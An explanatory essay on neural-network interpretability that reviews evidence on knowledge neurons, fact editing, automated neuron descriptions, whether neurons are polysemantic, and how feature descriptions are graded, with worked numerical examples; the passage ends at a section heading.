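Niu and colleagues also objected that the effects were too weak. Suppressing the number neurons changed BERT's choice of determiner in at most 5.2% of cases. They also cited tests by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits to facts succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. This objection weakens the label less than the first does, because other components may compensate for a suppressed neuron, as the backup name-movers do in GPT-2 small. But it counts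 against the idea that those few neurons alone store a fact.

Researchers still check both that suppressing neurons weakens the target fact and that it leaves other facts intact. Both checks are needed because a neuron that does nothing would pass a test for side effects. For example, in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), suppressing the neurons chosen by an earlier method left other knowledge the most intact but also had less effect on the target.

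### Locating a fact and editing it

If a method has found where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They examined whole layers rather than single neurons, so their results are more relevant to the reasoning behind knowledge neurons than to the attribution score.

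Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate a fact in a model. In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that returns, so it is 0.5 if the probability rises to 0.462.

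To edit a fact, they used ROME, a 2022 method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They measured success by how far the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the maximum possible rise:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and editing success at that layer was −0.13. For most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

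Part of this result comes from a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This restriction of range lowers correlations even between good measures. It can't be the whole explanation, though. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

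If both methods are supposed to find where a fact is stored, they clearly fail this test of convergent validity. Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows which layers carry a fact as the model processes a prompt, while editing shows where a change can override it. Changes in many layers could override the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence that it was stored at the edited location. Hase and colleagues list the knowledge-neuron study among the many that used interventions to validate a location.

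Niu and colleagues also questioned whether a successful ROME edit changes knowledge. After they edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as Canada's capital, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it answer that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still answered that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about the tracing results but reject the latter's suggestion that understanding mechanisms better may not help with editing. They think researchers have focused too narrowly on MLP layers and need to study the whole circuit.

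### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

The knowledge-neuron search starts with a fact and looks for neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, started with the neurons and asked GPT-4 what each one did. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe the procedure:

1. **Explain:** run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, and show GPT-4 the 20 that activate the neuron most, with its activation on each token. GPT-4 writes a short description.
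2. **Simulate:** give GPT-4 only the description and some texts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score:** calculate the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

score = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²]

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "days of the week", and the scoring texts contain these six tokens (the numbers are invented):

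| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 |
| pizza | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 0 |
| Friday | 9 | 10 |
| on | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 1 | 0 |

The score is 0.84, even though the description misses the neuron's strong response to "Google". Without "Google" in the sample, it would be 0.99. The score therefore depends heavily on which texts are sampled. Most neurons are rarely active, so random texts may contain hardly any activations to predict, and for this reason Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts.

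OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of the descriptions of the model's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, but that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activation (a score above about 0.71) for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

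The correlation measures only how well a description predicts activation. Bills and colleagues also defined an ablation score, which tests whether the predicted activations can replace the real ones inside the model:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output using predicted activations) / (change in output using the neuron's average activation)

If substituting the predicted activations shifts the model's output by 0.02 and substituting the average activation shifts it by 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. This score comes closer to testing what a neuron does, but it takes a lot of computation. "Language models can explain neurons in language models" found that the correlation between predicted and actual activations was a reasonable proxy and mostly used that correlation instead.

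OpenAI acknowledged that its method describes what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might be preparing the model for a capital letter or counting sentences. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation. Many researchers adopted the approach anyway, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025) wrote the first survey of such descriptions.

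### Checking the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested high-scoring descriptions. They drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they built one set of sentences containing words that fit the description and another containing words that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 generated the words for the first set and judged whether the words in the second set fit the description. A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

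About 64% of the words that fitted a description activated the neuron (precision), and only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the description (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The labels were therefore much better than chance but wrong too often to rely on.

The original score can miss false positives almost completely. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five top-activating texts and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is false. EleutherAI, a research group, made the same criticism of later scoring methods that rely on random counterexamples.

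Other descriptions captured a real regularity but named the wrong property. A neuron described as responding to "small or minor changes" was about as active on words such as "major" and "enormous". Another, described as responding to days of the week, activated on days only when they followed "on", and it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. In most cases, however, the activating words formed a coherent group with no clear relation to the description, which suggests that the neurons were polysemantic.

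The antonym case is a failure of discriminant validity, and the overall result is a failure of convergent validity, since two measures of a description's accuracy disagreed. Across the 300 neurons, the original score and F1 correlated at −0.1. The range is restricted here too, because all 300 scored at least 0.8, so this correlation can't show that the score is useless across all neurons. But among the best-scoring descriptions, a higher score was no reason for more trust.

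Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the causal role their labels suggest. In their illustration, they give the model "The year after 2023 is" but replace the activation of a "years" neuron with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should become 2001. They ran similar tests on numbers, verbs, places and other concepts, patching groups of neurons ranked by GPT-4's rating of how well the concept described them.

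Patching the neurons that ranked highest for a concept was about as effective as patching random neurons, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Neurons chosen directly because they were active on the concept's words and inactive on others did far better, so the model contained neurons that mattered to these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor guide to them. The comparison somewhat favored the directly chosen neurons, since they were selected using words from the test prompts. Even then, the effects came from groups of hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

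OpenAI had already acknowledged in its announcement that the method did not cover effects on the output, so this result contradicts a common reading of the labels more than it contradicts the original claims. Huang and colleagues accept that the descriptions can be useful for exploring hypotheses, but they are more doubtful about using ordinary language for labels. If a label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it isn't clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", which makes them hard to refute.

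### A different theme in every dataset

Labeling a neuron from its top-activating texts also requires choosing where those texts come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this choice can matter two years before the GPT-4 descriptions. Its "neurons" are the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence, not the MLP neurons discussed above.

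In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

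Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, but also in 82% of the sets that came from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 entries. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

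Selecting the top activations can produce such patterns by itself. BERT places similar sentences close together in its representation space, so neighbours share a topic. The sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours, so the top ten often share a topic even if the direction has no general connection with it. A second dataset occupies a different part of the space, so its top sentences share a different topic.

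Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for each part of this explanation. A simple classifier could identify which of the four datasets a sentence came from using only its vector. Where annotators had seen a pattern, the top sentences were also closer together in the full space. Unusual sentences contributed too, since the most distant 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of that dataset's top activations, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed them. Annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, since one reported a pattern for 56% of directions while another averaged 1.6 patterns per direction.

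The labels failed under distribution shift, because descriptions that fit the top sentences in one dataset did not fit those in the next. The procedure also had a problem with discriminant validity, since it produced labels just as readily for random directions, which nobody had reason to think meaningful. The paper recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets and using random directions as a control, which has been useful ever since.

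Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily across the fifths. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words, it did so in all four datasets, far more often than chance would produce, so they did not conclude that BERT's directions are meaningless. These broad trends are hard to see in ten sentences with extreme activations, each of which may involve several concepts at once.

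The GPT-4 descriptions could have had the same problem, since they were based on the top 20 of 50,000 texts. That may be one reason why half of the words that activated the neurons Huang and colleagues studied did not fit the descriptions. More recent methods are designed to cover a neuron's full range of activity. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sort a neuron's activations into several groups by meaning and revise each group's description based on how the neuron responds. Like much of the field, they still judge the result by how well it correlates with activation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) also evaluates only descriptions of what activates a neuron, and notes that descriptions of a neuron's effect on the output will need different tests.

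## Whether a neuron has one function: evidence from 2026

GPT-4's best descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL missed half of the words that activated those neurons. The usual explanation was that the neurons were polysemantic, which would make any single label misleading. In October and November 2026, three publications instead attributed the problem to how researchers had looked at neurons, and argued that a short label can name what most neurons do.

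### The case against one label per neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neural networks "often pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron". In their account, a model with too few neurons can use one neuron for two concepts that rarely occur together, with little harm to its performance, because the other active neurons usually indicate which concept is present. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice. The label "poetry" would be correct for only some of the images that activate such a neuron.

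The account also implies that the pairing is arbitrary. If poetry and dice share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, dice could just as well have shared one with volcanoes, so knowing half of a neuron's function doesn't help you guess the other half.

Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. A model with two neurons and two concepts could give each concept its own neuron, but it might instead represent the first by raising both neurons and the second by raising one and lowering the other. Both neurons would then be polysemantic, even though the model has enough neurons for its concepts. Superposition could also remain if every neuron had one function. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which all write into a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. If they mostly write different things, those things have to overlap there. Everything the 2026 publications report about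 neurons could therefore be true even if the residual stream is full of superposition.

### Two famous examples reread

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the older view. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that contains the view's best-known examples, and started the project in which GPT-4 described neurons. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence.

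The most famous polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of his essay on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat activate it, and round objects push its activation in the negative direction. Researchers had studied such neurons by having an algorithm synthesise the image that most activated each one. Because the training data contained so many cats and dogs, the algorithm added whiskers and fur, and the researchers took these for part of what the neuron detected.

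In the other example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah had thought that the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. In Leiphone's account, the "dog" neurons detect an object that faces the camera and has two symmetrical sides. Cammarata also says he knows of no second published circuit of the kind that *Zoom In* described.

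The V-shape label is better than "cats and cars" by Cronbach and Meehl's standard, because it predicts responses to fireboats and wheels that the old label doesn't. But two corrected examples can't establish how common arbitrary mixtures are, so Cammarata's experiments on whole networks are stronger evidence. He retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the original's last-layer neurons had seemed interpretable, but he found 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret in the new version, which had the same size and training data. A shortage of neurons can't explain why the original's were so hard to interpret if the same number suffices in the new version.

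Leiphone reports that he also made the shortage worse by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, this should force unrelated concepts together. Instead the neurons became coarser, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. The design is good because it manipulates the supposed cause directly. The result is not decisive, though, because Elhage and colleagues derived superposition for concepts that are rarely present, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. A layer that detects rarer things would be a fairer test.

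*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It compares the most important neurons with the most important principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations, and participants in a user study found them more interpretable. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute the result to its architecture. Testing that explanation would require repeating the comparison on his retrained network.

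### Offshoots, poles and the 90% estimate

Cammarata replaces superposition with recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and others develop from it. During training, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained model would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

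His figures for language models count each neuron as two units. In most recent models, a neuron's activation a is the product of two terms:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), and the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream

Here x is the neuron's input vector, and g, u and w are vectors learned in training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so SiLU(g · x) acts as a gate. If g · x is 2 and u · x is −3, the gate is open and the activation is about −5.3. If g · x is −4 and u · x is still −3, the gate is almost closed and the activation is only about 0.2. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles.

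From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, including those with minor offshoots. Another 7% or so do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He warns that these shares depend on the layer, on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic tool had also assigned this neuron "unrelated jobs", but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

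The 90% figure comes from a different model, different tools and a different standard than the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons for which GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activation. The 1.7% is based on how well a description predicts a neuron's activation on every token, while the 90% is based on judgements of whether a pole's uses belong together. Nobody has reported how either model would score on the other's test, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from cleaner neurons.

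Reactions to the essay were mixed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because a person can know what each part of an engine is without knowing how the engine runs. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

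### Sorting a neuron's firings by circuit

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They began by naming three results that would have counted against neurons, which few labelling studies do in advance. Neurons might rarely play any identifiable role, so that only groups or directions were meaningful. They might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron fires.

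For the first possibility, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero on every forward pass, and the loss rose by 2.9%. At a normal loss of 2.0 nats per token, that increase would lower the model's typical probability for the correct token by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which removes one common reason for preferring SAEs. Sparsity makes neurons convenient to study, but a sparse neuron could still respond to unrelated things, such as poetry and dice.

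The second possibility concerns meaning. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong firing of a neuron and which later neurons it affected, rather than asking whether the texts that activate the neuron are alike. They then grouped firings with similar circuits and called each group a mode. Two passages on unrelated subjects therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron's firings have similar causes and effects in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest, and the others had only a few modes. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

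Grouping by circuit has an advantage over grouping by topic, because nobody has to judge whether two topics, such as Colorado and tornadoes, are similar. The number of modes still depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same mode. With a loose enough criterion, every neuron has a single mode. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, the control that Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended after annotators saw patterns in random directions of BERT as often as in its neurons. Neurons and random directions need to be compared using the same criterion, because a method that also finds one dominant mode in a random direction is not measuring anything specific to neurons.

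AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the paper evaluates in four ways. In detection, a judge model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron fires in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts, but these are easy to reject, so a description that confused "minor" with "major" might score just as well. A vague description is less likely to pass mode classification, which requires it to distinguish the neuron's modes from one another.

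In simulation, the judge predicts the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers substitute the predictions for the real values in the model. The predictions undid 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible substitution could. For example, if removal raises the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% means that the predictions undo about 0.006. This is a much better test than a correlation because it weights each error by its effect on the model, but it applies only to strong activations.

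In the last test, input synthesis, a model wrote new text from the description alone. These texts made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is strong evidence that the descriptions name something the neurons respond to. The test can't show what a description leaves out. A neuron that responds to both poetry and dice but is labeled "poetry" would pass if the model wrote a poem that activated it strongly enough.

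### The neuron that adds "John"

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, defended neurons by looking at their outputs. One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream both when the model recalls the name of John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. A label based on the neuron's inputs would have to mention both computer security and the New Testament, which would make the neuron look like a textbook case of polysemanticity.

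An automated description of what activates this neuron already existed, but it doesn't mention John. Researchers had produced it from the texts on which the neuron's activation is most extreme, and texts about passwords and Gospels need not contain the name that the model is about to output. The gate is also open only when this neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector w. Someone who looked up the tokens that w promotes would therefore think the neuron promotes them, when it actually suppresses them.

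Shone and Dunlap interpret output vectors with the J-lens, or Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a model's later state changes when each number in an earlier state changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to produce one map per layer, from a vector to the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Using this method to interpret what neurons contribute, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

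This figure measures something narrower than whether neurons are polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron always adds its activation times one fixed vector. Its contribution can therefore vary only in size and sign, however many unrelated inputs activate it. A neuron that fires on a thousand unrelated subjects and promotes "the" after each of them would count as contributing one concept. The result is still informative because a fixed vector need not have a single meaning. It could promote "John" and "volcano" together, and if concepts were packed into neurons arbitrarily, we would expect many neurons to promote unrelated tokens like these.

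The count would miss several kinds of polysemanticity. A neuron could add one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole, never both at once. Later components could also use the same contribution for different purposes, for instance to output "John" in one text and to choose a masculine pronoun in another. The J-lens can also miss content that no single word expresses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that its readings can be noisy because some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. Noise could make a clean neuron look mixed or a mixed neuron look clean, so repeating the count with the J++ lens would show how much the 1% depends on the lens used.

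Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes output labels more useful, because a label like "adds John" can hold at layers other than 28. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits the evidence on knowledge neurons better than the idea that four neurons store the capital of Ireland does.

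### Giving a component several descriptions

Some researchers accept that a neuron may respond to several things and describe each one. PRISM, which Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes texts that strongly activate a component, represents their meanings as vectors, and clusters them. A language model then describes each cluster. PRISM also scores how similar the descriptions are, and counts a component as more polysemantic when they differ widely. NeuronScope is a similar method that also sorts activations by meaning.

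Giving a neuron several descriptions avoids one failure that Huang and colleagues documented, in which the label names one trigger and omits the rest. But PRISM's clustering algorithm must be given the number of clusters in advance, so the number of descriptions is not evidence of how many functions a neuron has. PRISM would probably give the "John" neuron one description about passwords and another about scripture. Both would be accurate, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the neuron is polysemantic.

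The approaches therefore disagree partly because they count different things.

| Approach | What it examines | What counts as one function |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, NeuronScope | Texts that activate the component | The texts are similar in meaning |
| Cammarata | Responses of one pole | One main job, with related offshoots |
| Tigges and colleagues | Circuits around strong firings | One mode, or one with most of the causal effect |
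| Shone and Dunlap | What the neuron adds to the residual stream | It does not add two unrelated concepts at once |

The later definitions are easier for a neuron to satisfy than "responds to one concept", which is what most researchers had meant by monosemantic. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as a single concept. They treat the similarity of the activating texts as a secondary question. A new definition is legitimate if readers can tell from the resulting label which definition the neuron satisfies. "Adds John" is a good label for the Llama neuron, but "John neuron" is a poor one because a reader may expect the neuron to activate on text about people called John and not on text about password security.

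Nobody has compared these definitions on the same neurons. Cammarata's estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, the modes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the "John" neuron from Llama. To follow Campbell and Fiske's procedure, researchers would sample neurons from one model, apply every definition to them, and check whether the same neurons have one mode, similar activating texts and a single concept in their output.

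### Weak activations

A label that covers only strong activations leaves most of a neuron's activity undescribed. The best argument for accepting this is that loss rose by only 2.9% when Tigges and colleagues kept just the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the model selects for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examines how far this result generalises. Tigges and colleagues had left intact the shared expert, a further group of neurons that is active on every token. With that group included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, but the model still needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

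The same post applies that limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The falling share supports the claim that neurons are sparse, but the rising number makes it harder to follow a computation by reading labels, even if every label is correct.

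Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A router assigns each token to certain experts, so an expert's neurons receive only some of the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

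An average loss can also miss rare but important effects. If weak activations mattered in only one passage out of 10,000, removing them would barely change the average, even if the model's output on that passage were ruined. The cases that worry safety researchers are often rare in this way. Measuring the loss separately on long reasoning, rare languages and attempts to deceive would be more informative than a lower average.

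### Unfamiliar texts and generous judges

The BERT illusion showed that a neuron's label can change with the dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same objection to Goodfire's results and proposes testing the descriptions on texts that include invented patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks. It also suggests a standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A label such as "Colorado" could score almost perfectly on detection and still fail this standard, since anyone reading the passage can see that it is about Colorado.

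Goodfire's descriptions are less exposed to this problem than labels based on ten sentences, because they draw on a 10-billion-token corpus and a larger range of activations. Input synthesis also produces new texts, but these fit the description, and the objection concerns texts that activate the neuron without fitting it.

Relatedness is harder to judge, because people are good at finding connections. Leiphone illustrates recursive generalization with a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but enough steps can link almost any two concepts, so a judge who accepts such chains will rarely find a neuron polysemantic. The 1% figure could be too low for the same reason. If a judge recognised only one in five unrelated pairs, the true share would be about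 5%.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including some causal analyses, yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent signs of social emotion. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against an explicit alternative. For the claims about neurons, one alternative is that a capable agent can write a convincing account of any unit. Running the same agents and judges on an untrained copy of the model would measure how often that happens.

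### Measurements on which the two views differ

Both views are consistent with some neurons having one function and others not, so another estimate of the percentage that do will not decide between them. The views differ on why certain inputs activate the same neuron, which leads to predictions that researchers can test.

| Measurement | If the packing is arbitrary | If neurons grow from one function |
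|---|---|---|
| Train the same model from several random starting points | Different concepts share a neuron in each run | Similar combinations recur |
| Have raters compare two uses of one neuron with uses of two different neurons | Raters find both pairs equally unrelated | Raters find the first pair more related |
| Predict a neuron's next use from an earlier training checkpoint | Predictions do no better than chance | Predictions beat chance |
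| Retrain a language model with far fewer neurons | Unrelated concepts merge | Neurons become coarser |
| Trace what later components read | They need particular combinations of neurons to recover a concept | They can use individual neurons |

The comparison by raters takes the least work and would answer the objection about generous judges. The raters must not know which pairs come from the same neuron, and the control pairs should come from neurons in the same layer that are active about equally often. A finding that 90% of neurons have related uses would be strong evidence for Cammarata if raters could link only 10% of the control pairs, but very weak evidence if they could link 85%. Predicting a neuron's growth is a stricter test. A rater can explain how "iy" became "do it yourself" after it has happened, but to predict it, the rater would have to name that phrase, or something close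 to it, while the neuron still responded only to "diy".

The last row matters for anyone who uses the labels. Suppose later components respond to "John" only when this neuron and five others are active together. The neuron's label would still be accurate, but someone who changed or monitored the neuron alone would find it had little to do with whether the model named John.

inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim. To be comparable with the older results, such a study should also report precision and recall, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-4's descriptions.

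## How feature descriptions are graded, and what the grades measure

Once a language model has described an SAE's features, researchers usually have another model grade the descriptions. They then use the average grade to argue that one SAE is more interpretable than another. Simulation, the method first used to grade GPT-4's neuron descriptions, is expensive for an SAE with millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced several cheaper tests, two of which, detection and fuzzing, have become common. They estimate that grading 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

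### Detection and fuzzing

In both tests, the judge answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, which Tigges and colleagues also used for neurons, the judge decides whether a short text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. Paulo and colleagues' prompts for the judge include sample items for a feature described as words for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position".

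| Test | Item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | Yes |
| Detection | A passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | No |
| Fuzzing | The Gronkowski passage, with "tight end" marked | Yes |
| Fuzzing | A passage about offensive line coaches, with "about" and "men" marked | No |

The last item is about football, but the marked words are not positions, so a grader can't judge it by topic alone. A description's boundaries can also be unclear. In the detection prompt, a passage about tackles and guards counts as activating and one about a defensive end does not, although neither mentions a tight end.

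Runs often contain more activating than non-activating examples, so a judge that always says yes can have a high raw accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating examples accepted + share of non-activating examples rejected)

Suppose a run has 20 activating and 5 non-activating examples. A judge that accepts all 25 is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. A judge that accepts 18 of the 20 and rejects 3 of the 5 has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75.

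### Which tokens, which passages

Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for the same 800 descriptions. Fuzzing correlated at 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but detection correlated at only 0.44 with simulation. Fuzzing and simulation scores depend mostly on whether a description identifies the right tokens, while detection scores depend on whether it identifies the right passages. Against human ratings of 81 descriptions, the correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

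This is reasonable convergent evidence, but a description can do well on one test and fail the other. One feature, described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scores 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge correctly matches a marked "is" to the description, but the description doesn't help it pick out the passages that activate the feature, because most passages contain such a verb.

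A description's score also depends on which examples are used to write and test it. A description written from one feature's strongest activations covered only the concept of a buffer. One written from the feature's full range of activations also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. This difference appeared only because the test included weak activations.

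None of these scores measures what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues also amplified features, had a model describe the effect, and scored those descriptions separately. Features with low fuzzing scores were slightly more likely to have better descriptions of their effects. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' finding that high input scores and high output scores rarely occur in the same feature.

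### Whether a grade repeats

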